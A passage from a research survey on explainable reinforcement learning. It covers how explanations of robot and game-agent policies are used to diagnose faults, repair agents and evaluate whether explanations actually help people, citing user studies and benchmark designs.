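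The percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which the team trained on only 30 features that they had labelled by hand for each dataset. For LIBERO, it estimates the probability that a feature is general as

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where o is how many times the feature switches on in each run where it appears, c is the share of runs where it appears, a is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the run it stays on each time. Take a feature that comes on once in every run, reaches a strength of 1 and lasts for a tenth of the run. The formula gives it a 49% chance of being general. If it came on twice per run, the figure would be 87%.

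The classifier therefore tends to undervalue events that happen only once in a run. Swann and colleagues' feature for completing a task appears in over 99% of LIBERO runs, but the classifier gives it only 58%. They acknowledge that the classifier mislabels some general features and recommend using the percentages mainly for comparison. Policies trained on more varied data did have a larger share of general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three measurements to the same four and also trains its classifier on features that people checked by hand.

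Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from the way Swann and colleagues extracted and named them. They say the earlier team averaged the activity of all tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder, which could mix the coming movement with the background. People then named each feature by looking at the runs where it fired, without testing the name on other runs. MIND keeps the tokens separate and tests each name on new runs.

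This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't isolate it. Ahmed and colleagues did not train a version of MIND on averaged tokens or apply the earlier classifier to their own features. Their results also don't show that general features are common in OpenVLA. Depending on the group of tasks, only 28 to 59 of the 16,384 features (less than 0.4%) kept a name for a state or a decision at new starting positions. These counts may undercount general features, because they leave out some features, such as those for objects in particular image patches, and a feature can be general without matching a concept on the list.

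MIND named far more features in π0.5, with 4,425 features covering only 31 concepts. But it tested those names on new layouts of the same tasks, so a feature that works in only one task could pass. Swann and colleagues might class such a feature as memorised. The two teams partly disagree because they use different standards for what counts as general.

Two other studies are relevant to the dispute but do not settle it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined three robot policies over more than 25,000 runs and found that vision dominates how they combine their inputs. If so, it would not be surprising if many features responded to particular scenes, but such features could still be useful in other scenes. Ahmed and colleagues cite this study and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues,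 2026) as work that checks the meaning of features by clamping them while the robot runs. Clamping can show that a feature affects movement, but a memorised feature may affect movement too.

Memorised features may be evidence of a fault. Swann and colleagues cite tests in which VLAs that succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard tasks failed almost every time after systematic changes to the setting. A robot could fail because it repeats a movement memorised from one training scene in a different room, and a feature tied to that scene might reveal the cause. MIND would probably leave this feature out of its explanation, because a feature's name passes the final test only if the feature fires in at least five new runs and no single run supplies more than half of the firings.

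## Turning a diagnosis into a repair

A developer who learns that a robot arm is repeating a movement memorised from one room still has to decide what to change. She could add recordings from other rooms, crop the background out of the camera images or use the arm only where it works. Delfosse and colleagues fixed their Pong agent by removing the opponent from its inputs, and LEGIBLE overrides a policy with extracted rules. There are also other ways to repair a system after a diagnosis.

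A better score after the repair doesn't show that the explanation helped. Most repairs also involve new data, more training or a person who already knows what the agent should have done, and any of these alone could raise the score.

### Patching a Super Mario agent

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let players repair an agent in a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. The player pauses the game, goes back to the moment before the mistake and asks why the agent acted as it did or why it didn't do something else. The program answers by filling in a template with two features of the situation, a rating of how safe the action is, the agent's short-term goal and a comparison with another action.

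The player then uses the same template to enter a correction, choosing from its menus the features that should matter, a better action and a goal. For instance, if Mario keeps running into an enemy, the player can specify that when an enemy is at this distance, Mario should jump right to kill it.

The program retrains the agent rather than just adding this as a rule. It sets up a small training environment that matches the chosen features and rewards the agent only for reaching the chosen goal. The agent starts with the suggested action and then follows its old policy, but acts at random 20% of the time, a rate that rises by 5 percentage points after each failure. After the agent has reached the goal three times, the program works out a new policy from this practice and uses it in every state with the same features. The whole process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

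Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning tried the system on a level designed to make the agent fail in three places. Twelve got the agent to the end, needing an average of 25 minutes to fix the three bugs. The thirteenth could not fix one of the bugs. Only eight of the thirteen said they had managed to make every change they wanted.

The study had no baseline without explanations. All 13 participants had played the game before. They could see that Mario should have jumped, and they could have filled in the form without reading the answer above it.

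One bug suggests that the explanations weren't always necessary. It made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him, but the explanation in the paper's example mentions an empty square and the enemy's distance, not the coins. The patch still worked, probably because it applied to any enemy in that position, with or without coins. The program picks the two features in the explanation by counting which appear most often in states of similar value, which is a weak guide to what caused the action.

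Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the bugs in a more traditional way, by changing the reward and training eight new agents. This took between three and seven hours. Two of the agents still had all three bugs, and the other six had only the one with the coins. The patches were much faster and fixed a bug that the new rewards did not. But this compares two ways of changing an agent, and doesn't show whether people choose better changes when they have an explanation.

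### Marking what matters during training

A person can also give explanations to the agent. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) present EXPAND, a method in which a trainer watches a recent run every few episodes, judges actions as good or bad, and marks the objects in the image that matter for the decision. An object detector and a tracker put boxes around the marked objects and carry the boxes from frame to frame, so the trainer doesn't have to draw each one.

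The judgements act directly on the Q-values. If the trainer approves of an action that the agent wouldn't choose, training closes the gap between that action's Q-value and the highest one. If the trainer rejects the action the agent would choose, training pushes that action's Q-value at least a fixed margin below the next best action's.

The boxes serve to make extra training images. The program blurs everything outside them to different degrees and penalises the network if its Q-values change:

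L = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/n) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

Here fᵢ(s) is one of g blurred copies of the state s, and n is the number of actions. (The paper's printed formula for the blurring would blur the inside of the boxes instead, which contradicts its text and is presumably a slip.)

Suppose a trainer marks the packing table for the warehouse robot that follows a blue lamp. The robot's Q-values are 4 for left and 3 for right with the lamp visible, and 2 and 5 with it blurred. The penalty is the average change, (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, and the network can reduce it by relying less on the lamp. The trainer doesn't need to know that the lamp is the problem, because training treats everything outside the boxes as irrelevant. If she forgets to mark a shelf, training also teaches the robot to ignore it.

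Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on four Atari games and on Pixel-Taxi, a grid game in which a taxi collects a passenger. They report that it learned faster than methods that use only good-or-bad judgements, and used over 30% fewer signals from the trainer. This comparison helps to separate the value of the boxes from that of the judgements. The team also compared EXPAND with standard ways of altering training images that ignore what matters in them. This helps to rule out the possibility that any altered images would have worked as well.

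The saving in human effort may be smaller than 30%, because a judgement with boxes takes more work than a judgement alone. In EXPAND, the trainer also marks images throughout training instead of starting from a diagnosed failure, so the results measure how quickly an agent learns, not how much of a known fault a repair removes.

### Asking the user what should not matter

In the main example of *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), someone asks a new household robot to fetch a mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The mug is glass, but the robot trained only with ceramic and metal ones. The owner can't easily tell whether the mug's material, its location or the table caused the failure.

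The repair has five steps:

1. The user demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. The program changes features of the scene, such as an object's colour or material, and runs the policy in each edited version.
3. It selects the smallest change that makes the policy act as the user did, and shows the user the failed run beside the successful one.
4. The user decides whether the changed feature should matter for the task.
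5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with every other value of that feature and trains the policy on the copies.

Step 3 minimises the number of changed features on condition that

|aₜ′ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

where aₜ′ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the user's action, and ε is a small tolerance. Most of Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders images failed a similar check.

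The program can't carry out step 4 by itself because the answer depends on what the user wants. One person would want the robot to fetch the glass mug, while another would call it a cup and want it left alone.

For the warehouse robot, the user would demonstrate the correct turn with the lamp in its new place. The program would find that the policy makes the same turn if the lamp hangs above the packing table, and the user would answer that the lamp shouldn't matter. The program would then copy the demonstration with the lamp in many places to supply the missing training data. In one of the paper's test environments, objects come in 81 colours, so one demonstration could yield about 80 copies.

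This works only if the lamp is on the program's list of features and the program can edit it. Peng and colleagues assume both, which is reasonable in a simulator but harder to guarantee in a real building. The copies also keep the user's original movements, so they would teach the wrong movements if the changed feature required a different grip.

The researchers tested the method with real users in three simulated environments, including one where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They report that counterfactual runs helped users identify irrelevant features significantly more accurately, and that retraining the policies took fewer demonstrations.

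The demonstration and the edited copies would improve many policies even if nobody saw an explanation. The explanation contributes by helping the user choose which feature to vary. To measure that contribution, researchers could give two groups the same demonstration and the same number of copies, but show only one group the counterfactual run before they choose the feature. Users' accuracy at naming irrelevant features is close to such a measure, but a wrong choice matters more for some faults than for others, so researchers would still need to check how the retrained policies perform.

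### Repairs without a named cause

Some repairs involve no diagnosis by a person. *RICE* (2024) uses an explanation method to mark the states critical to an agent's result, then restarts training from those states. If most of the warehouse robot's runs succeed or fail at a glass door three minutes from the start, restarting at the door lets it make many attempts in the time one full run takes.

Restarting training from new states helps an agent even without an explanation, though. The explanation's contribution is only the improvement beyond what the agent would gain from the same amount of training with restarts from randomly chosen states. Even a clear advantage over random restarts would show that the method had found where the agent needed practice, but not that anyone had learned what was wrong.

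In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a VLA using its own failed runs. For each of four simulated tasks, they collected 50 successful and 50 failed runs and reused 50 demonstrations from the VLA's original training. GPT-5.5 looked at the images from each failed run and marked when the failure began, but did not have to give a cause.

The repair leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. It adds eight small networks, each of which can adjust the VLA's internal activity just before the VLA turns it into movement, and a selector that picks one of them or none. The small networks learn to produce usable movements from the demonstrations. The selector learns from the recorded runs to pick none while things go well and to pick a network around the start of a failure. That network's adjustment should bring the activity closer to that of similar moments in successful runs.

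| Version | Average success on four simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 49.5% |
| Added networks trained on demonstrations only | 49.3% |
| All weights retrained on demonstrations | 52.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with new runs | 55.8% |
| FailPatch | 60.5% |
| FailPatch with failure times marked by people | 61.0% |

In the second row, the same added networks gained nothing from more training on demonstrations, so the improvement of 11 percentage points depends on the recorded runs. Having people rather than GPT-5.5 mark the failures added only half a point, or two runs out of 400, which could easily be chance.

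Results were similar for a physical two-armed robot on three tasks, including folding a dishcloth. The robot succeeded in 37 of 90 attempts before the repair, 39 with the added networks trained only on demonstrations, and 52 with FailPatch.

Marking when a failure began seems to matter. Yu and colleagues also retrained the policy with labels for whether each run had succeeded. Average success fell to 40.8% when they labelled every moment of a failed run "failure", and to 46.0% when they labelled only the moments after the failure began.

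Anyone who wants to show that human diagnosis is worth the effort should therefore compare it with a repair of this kind, which uses the same failed runs but no stated cause. FailPatch needs dozens of failures for each task, and it still failed in about 40% of the simulated runs. A diagnosis might avoid these limits. For example, a person who recognised a loose camera could tighten it after the first failure.

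### Correcting a fixed VLA with one sentence

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ask how much a person can repair, without retraining, by watching one failed run and writing a sentence about it. They began by sorting the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated household tasks whose instructions were not in the models' fine-tuning data. One person labelled all 133 model-instruction pairs with at least one failed run.

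| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the image |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | It reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too high |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | It completes the first step and abandons the second |

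The CorrectVLA method is meant only for execution misalignment. Someone watches the failed run and writes, for example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." GPT-5 mini translates this into a direction, a size and a time window. The word "more" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the robot's controller allows. In later runs, the program adds a push of that size and direction to the policy's movements, but only during that window.

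A push can lower the gripper to the right height, but it can't convey which bowl to take or how to fold a shirt. So by Kwon and colleagues' own count, a push can't fix over 70% of the failing instructions.

In simulation, the program replayed each correction only on runs that had failed. It recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks, which would raise success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On unfamiliar tasks it recovered 33 of 328, which would raise success from 27.1% to 34.4%. The 328 failures include all those that the method isn't meant to fix.

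These figures flatter the method in two ways. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, and Kwon and colleagues did not test plain retries. A push that helps a failing run can also spoil a run that would have succeeded, which a test on failed runs alone can't reveal. The paper gives the true change in the success rate as

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

where p is the original failure rate, ρ is the share of failures that the correction recovers, and β is the share of successes that it spoils.

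The researchers checked this for a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave. The correction recovered 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes:

Δ = 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

The repair worked in more than half of the failed runs, but overall success fell from 82% to 76%. Looking only at the failed runs would have hidden this drop.

The evidence from a physical arm is stronger because the program used the correction in every trial, so the results include any harm the correction caused. The team moved the robot's base, which made the robot miss its grasps, and then wrote one correction for each failing set of ten trials.

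| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only the last two rows directly test a class of failure that a sentence is not expected to fix. In both tasks the robot completed at most one step, which the researchers classify as a planning failure. They wrote no corrections for misunderstood instructions or wrong objects, so they infer from how the method works that a push can't fix these errors.

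The gains here can't come from extra data or training, because the team used neither. Much of the improvement seems to come from the person's judgement of how far the robot missed, and when. GPT-5 mini, given the same failed simulated runs, wrote corrections in the same form but recovered none of the runs in up to ten attempts. But a badly chosen push may ruin a run that a plain retry would have completed, so this result doesn't replace the missing comparison with plain retries. The team also didn't test a constant offset, which might have worked as well if an engineer had measured how far the base had moved.

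The researchers wrote the corrections themselves from video, without an explanation from any of the methods described so far. It is not yet known whether an ordinary supervisor could judge the push as well. The correction also has to stay in place for as long as the base is used, and each new arrangement needs another sentence.

### When the policy can't use the words

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simpler repair, telling the robot "push right, slightly" and letting it adjust, fails. The researchers added an unknown error to every movement command of a simulated robot, so its hand kept drifting away from where the policy sent it. The observer was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a person. It compared the commanded movements with the actual ones, looked at the latest images and described the correction in words.

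When the team added these words to the instruction, the robot did worse than with no feedback.

| Version | Constant error | Random error | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| Feedback added to the instruction | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Observer's estimate subtracted from the commands | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| RoboThink | 87% | 84% | 89% |

The policy could not act on a correct diagnosis because it had only learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the milk" and could not connect "push right" with a change in its movements. It reacted to the presence of the extra text but moved the same way when the team reversed the text's meaning.

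RoboThink trains the policy to use such feedback. During training, the program runs the robot with artificial errors, and the observer estimates each error. If the policy's planned movement is a and the estimate is d, the target for training becomes

a′ = a − d

If the commands drift 0.1 to the left, for example, the policy learns to aim 0.1 further right when given the matching feedback. A policy could learn to guess the target from the image and ignore the feedback, so in half of the examples, the program swaps in feedback about a different error and changes the target to match. The same image appears with several correct targets, and only the feedback indicates which one applies.

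The main policy in these tests has one part that processes the scene and the task, and another that produces the movements. RoboThink gives the feedback only to the second part, because the robot did no better than the untrained policy when both parts received it.

The researchers separated the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training. With an eighth of the training runs, a policy trained on the corrected movements but without the feedback succeeded 0% of the time with a constant error and 22% with a random one. A policy trained on the same runs with the feedback and all the other components succeeded 82% and 80% of the time, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

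However, the third row of the table shows that this fault can be repaired without words. An engineer who knows the format of the commands can subtract the observer's estimate and leave the policy unchanged. The diagnosis was also easier than most, because the observer knew in advance that the commands might drift and had a table of the resulting movements. A language model that saw only this table of movements, with no images, still raised success to 78% and 76%. The same feedback could not repair a policy that follows a blue lamp, because that policy's commands match its movements.

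In RoboThink, the observer handles a wrong goal by rewriting the robot's instruction, which addresses some of the misunderstandings that a push can't correct. When the robot received the wrong task and only the observer knew the right one, rewriting the instruction raised success from 0% to 96%.

Rewriting the instruction isn't enough if the robot has already made progress on the wrong task, because the half-finished scene is unlike anything in its training data. The robot completed the new task in 7% of runs with the corrected instruction alone, and in 91% when it first retraced its movements with the gripper open. Retracing requires no training, but it works only if the robot can undo what it has done, so it could help after the robot takes a milk carton off a shelf but not after it breaks a glass.

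### Judging whether the update helped

After a repair, people often decide whether to keep it by watching the agent. In Hilpert, Hou and colleagues' *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), 34 people watched clips of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm that pushes medicine across a table, taken from early, middle and late in training. Their estimates of the robots' progress followed the actual rewards, including when the faster learner changed from one robot to the other.

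Their explanations of what they saw were less well founded. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the inferences of these participants, and of nine others in an earlier round, into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. One inference from the earlier round was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward had no term for safety. Someone who believes this might expect the agent to stay careful in a new building. The paper gives examples of such misreadings but doesn't count them.

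Both robots in the larger study also improved throughout, so someone who assumed that more training always helps would have seen no evidence against it. In practice, a repair can make a policy worse.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people notice this. They recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280. Each participant watched an agent collect coloured balls in a small grid world with lava, and corrected its actions wherever they disagreed. The program then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of a few similar policies agreed most with the corrections. It repeated this five times. Because the researchers had trained all the policies in advance, they could measure exactly whether each replacement was better, on average, over 18 starting boards.

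The participants fell into four groups:

- 69 people learned only that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update automatically.
- 62 saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- 76 saw them side by side on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 saw them side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

People in the last three groups could keep the new policy or return to the old one. Those who saw the board with the largest difference made significantly better choices overall than each of the other groups. In the group with automatic updates, 65% of updates improved the average score, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

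The differences were largest for harmful updates, a category that includes any update that did not raise the score.

| Correct choices | Same board as the corrections | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, judged over all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates, judged on the board with the corrections | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw only the familiar board accepted 58% of the harmful updates, more than the 50% expected from random guessing, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. That board shows whether the agent now does what the person asked for there, but a policy can improve on that board and get worse elsewhere. Even with the most revealing board, people accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates.

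The main comparisons are probably less certain than their p-values suggest. The test statistics are too large for one result per person, so the tests seem to have treated several choices by the same person as independent. The gap for harmful updates is probably too wide for this to account for it.

Participants' opinions again did not match how well they did. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups. When asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, people who saw the familiar board gave significantly higher ratings than those who saw the board with the largest difference.

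A developer would have trouble copying the best display exactly. The program had to know the correct scoring and run both policies on many boards to find the one with the largest difference. It could have used the same information to report which policy had the higher average. When only the user knows what counts as good behaviour, the program would have to look for boards where the two policies act differently, without knowing which one the user would prefer.

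Showing a supervisor only one extreme board can also mislead her. Suppose a repaired warehouse robot scores 1 point more than before in 17 layouts and 10 points less in the eighteenth. Its average score has risen by about 0.4 points, but the supervisor would see only the layout where it got worse. She might be right to reject the update if the lost points represent a collision, but she would need to see the other layouts to know what gains she was giving up.

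## Measuring whether explanations improve diagnosis and repair

People in the policy-update study gave better ratings to the display that led them to accept more harmful updates. A researcher who collected only ratings would have recommended the wrong display. Some measures of an explanation are much more closely tied than others to whether the robot ends up working.

Suppose a developer receives an explanation of why the warehouse robot turned left towards the blue lamp. A researcher could test the explanation in four ways. The table starts with the one that least directly measures whether the explanation helps the developer repair the robot.

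| Measure | What the developer does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates how clear or helpful the explanation is | Whether she learned anything true |
| Predicting actions | Says which way the robot will turn next | Whether she knows that the turn is wrong |
| Naming the goal or fault | Says what the robot is steering by | Whether she can fix it |
| Performance after repair | Changes the robot and sends it out again | Whether she needed the explanation |

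A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The developer could like a saliency map but misread it. She could predict every turn from the lamp's position and still mistake the lamp for a sensible landmark, or identify the lamp as the fault and have no way to retrain the policy. Researchers often use the easier measures because a rating takes seconds to collect and a repair can take hours of training. Many don't run user studies. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included one.

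### Ratings and predictions

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Participants' ratings of an explanation record their opinions, which can shift with the wording of a question or the mix of participants. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings alongside a performance test, because comparing the two shows whether people know when an explanation has misled them.

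One paper lists five objective measures for debugging. The simplest is to ask people to predict the agent's next action. This works in almost any environment, but people may be able to guess the answer, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions to finish a task could be predictable at each step and still puzzling overall. Researchers can instead ask people to identify the agent's overall goal, but this requires training several agents on different rewards. Asking what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions would suit long tasks best, but there is no agreed definition of such a sub-goal, so researchers would have to label recordings of the agent by hand.

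The fourth measure is whether people can pick which change to a situation would alter the agent's action. The fifth is how long they take to answer, which is easy to record but very noisy.

A test of an explanation is unfair if the explanation contains the answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers can't test an explanation by asking for the agent's next action if the explanation mentions that action, or test a counterfactual explanation by asking about a changed situation if the explanation shows that change. Das and colleagues' study had this problem because it gave people watching a failed robot sentences that named the cause of the failure, then asked them to name the cause.

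Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. That group could instead receive a plain description of the agent's next action, to show how much people can work out from the behaviour alone.

None of the five measures covers repair. Gyevnar and Towers list task completion, but only for people who work alongside an agent, not those who debug one.

### Four goals for Ms. Pacman

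Towers and colleagues put goal prediction into practice with 100 people recruited online. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with its own reward:

- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each energy pill eaten and each blue ghost caught
- 0.5 points for each step survived
- −0.5 points for each step survived, so that the agent does best by dying quickly

Each question showed one image from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision. Participants chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would score 25%. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training. The second was a reward forecast, which described and plotted the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence describing the agent's next action, and the fourth was a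 SARFA saliency map.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The confidence columns combine the answers "confident" and "very confident".

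One goal raised participants' average accuracy with reward forecasts to 34.9%. They recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The dying agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by noticing a minus sign, without understanding anything else in the forecast. To tell the other agents apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency shown, and few could. Forecasts of this kind will therefore probably help a developer whose robot has several positive rewards less than the average suggests.

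The result for action descriptions is uneven for a different reason. Participants scored 46.5% when the agent's goal was to survive and averaged about 23% for the other goals. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, compared with the 100 expected if they had chosen all four options equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive, which would raise the score for that goal regardless of the explanation.

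With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, participants most often thought that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people infer the goal for which a person would need the marked objects, while the network may use those objects for something else.

Only with videos did participants identify each goal more often than they would have by guessing. With videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with between five and nine for each of the other explanations and about five expected from guessing. However, people who saw videos still mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one about as often as they recognised it.

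A video also shows several seconds of play, while the other explanations came with a single image. No group watched an ordinary clip of the agent, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the video showed a similar situation from training. The action descriptions come closest to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. Compared with action descriptions, reward forecasts raised accuracy by about six percentage points and saliency maps lowered it by about six.

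### Confidence without accuracy

Participants were often wrong when they were confident. They were confident in 55% of their answers about action descriptions, but only 28% of those answers were right, barely more than for guesses. Of the 48 most confident answers, only 21% were right. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with confidence only for the videos, and even there about two in five of the most confident answers were wrong.

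Participants' sense of understanding was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the videos and the action descriptions almost equally well, yet they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. They gave reward forecasts the lowest average ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, although forecasts ranked second in accuracy. A company that chose between forecasts and action descriptions by asking its operators would have picked the action descriptions, even though participants were less accurate with them.

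The study itself may partly explain the poor results. Some participants commented that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey did not check attention after the introduction. People who clicked at random would lower the accuracy and hide any real link between ratings and accuracy. The agents also sometimes played badly for their own goals, which makes a goal harder to recognise. But the results for the videos show that many participants were trying, and 16 questions for each of 100 people is a fair amount of data for estimating overall averages, though not for judging individuals.

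The participants were also members of the public. Developers would find reward forecasts more familiar, so the methods might rank differently with them. But the study gives no reason to assume that developers' confidence would predict their accuracy any better.

### Summaries, reward bars and alternative outcomes

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues compared explanation methods by asking people which of two rewards mattered more to an agent. They analysed results from 127 people who judged simulated cars and 159 who judged Pacman agents. Half of the conditions used moments chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, and half used moments drawn at random from the recordings. Within each half, people saw either short clips or still images with reward bars.

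Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to higher accuracy than random clips in Pacman but not in the driving simulator. Across all agents, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the reward bars made no significant difference. It seemed to help only when the comparison was harder, as with a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Pacman agent whose predicted rewards for ghosts and ordinary pills were close.

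| What participants saw | Recognised that the car preferred speed | Recognised that Pacman preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

Participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would score about 33%. For the Pacman agent, even the best result was no better than guessing. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, and the researchers chose these comparisons after finding no overall benefit from combining the methods, so the table is weak evidence for using both.

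The test also suited reward bars, because participants had to say which reward the agent prefers and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the choice of moments mattered so little.

The indifferent option may also explain why Amitai and colleagues described scores below 50% as better than guessing in their study of alternative outcomes. Their questionnaire may have had the same third option, since their three agents had exactly the same rewards as three of the cars in the earlier study and two of the researchers worked on both. If so, guessing would score 33%, and a score below 50% could still be better than guessing.

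The advantage of combining alternative outcomes with reward bars was greatest for a car whose two main preferences, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane, are easy to confuse. The combination may help because the bars show what the agent expects and the video shows what that looks like on the road. In another experiment, which used randomly chosen moments, neither method alone reliably beat guessing, but the combination did.

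Participants often preferred explanations that helped them less. In the second study, 57% ranked the alternative outcomes first, although people were right only 40% of the time with them, compared with 48% for reward bars and 63% for the combination. In the first study, the group that saw only ordinary clips reported the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) and had the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that people were more satisfied with more helpful explanations. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars raised accuracy without a matching rise in satisfaction or confidence.

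These experiments don't produce a general ranking of methods, because a method can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. A developer with a faulty robot doesn't know beforehand which kind of question to ask.

### Building a house with a robot

An accurate, informative explanation can still slow people down. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in the video game Minecraft. A simulated robot gathered materials and made parts for a house, while a person could also gather materials but had to do all the building.

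The robot followed small decision trees that the researchers had written by hand. Some explanations gave the robot's current decision as a short phrase, and others showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Both kinds were faithful because the trees controlled the robot.

In a first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next.

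In a second study, 30 other people built the house with the robot three times, once with the phrase, once with the tree and once with no explanation. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers timed each person building alone beforehand and used the two clusters in those times to label 17 people experts and 13 novices.

| | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, compared with no explanation | Faster | No significant benefit |
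| Experts, compared with no explanation | Slower with explanations overall | Slower with explanations overall |

Novices also finished significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree. Experts were even slower when the display showed the robot's guesses about what they were doing as well as its own policy. The explanations were correct, so Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts spent more time reading them than the explanations saved. The robot was designed to cooperate, and an experienced player could probably predict what it would do by watching it.

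Although the explanations slowed experts down, participants as a whole rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation. Experts' ratings didn't differ noticeably from novices', so the ratings alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

The groups were small, and the researchers decided how to split the participants only after collecting the data, so another study should confirm the difference. The robot also had no fault. A supervisor diagnosing a robot that keeps failing can stop it and take her time, so the time and attention needed to read an explanation matter less. The result applies more directly to a supervisor who has to watch a working robot and read an explanation at once. An experienced warehouse operator might do better with a display that she can open when something looks wrong.

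### A score for the repaired agent

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL to measure repair directly. They plan to plant a fault in an agent, give a repairer one explanation method, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair. The repairer, which they call the coder, is a language model that writes and runs code. The paper describes the design and has no results yet.

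The coder works in a sealed environment without internet access. It can read the source code, inspect the agent's weights, run experiments, retrain the agent and submit a repair. It receives a package with the explanation method's software, papers and instructions. It can use the method repeatedly, for instance to make a second saliency map that tests an idea it got from the first. A separate environment that the coder can't alter then runs the repaired agent and measures its performance.

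Let P be the agent's average performance on its task. Then

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Here P_healthy is the performance of the same agent without the planted fault. Suppose the broken agent scores 20 points and the healthy one 100. A coder with an explanation method brings the agent up to 60:

(60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5

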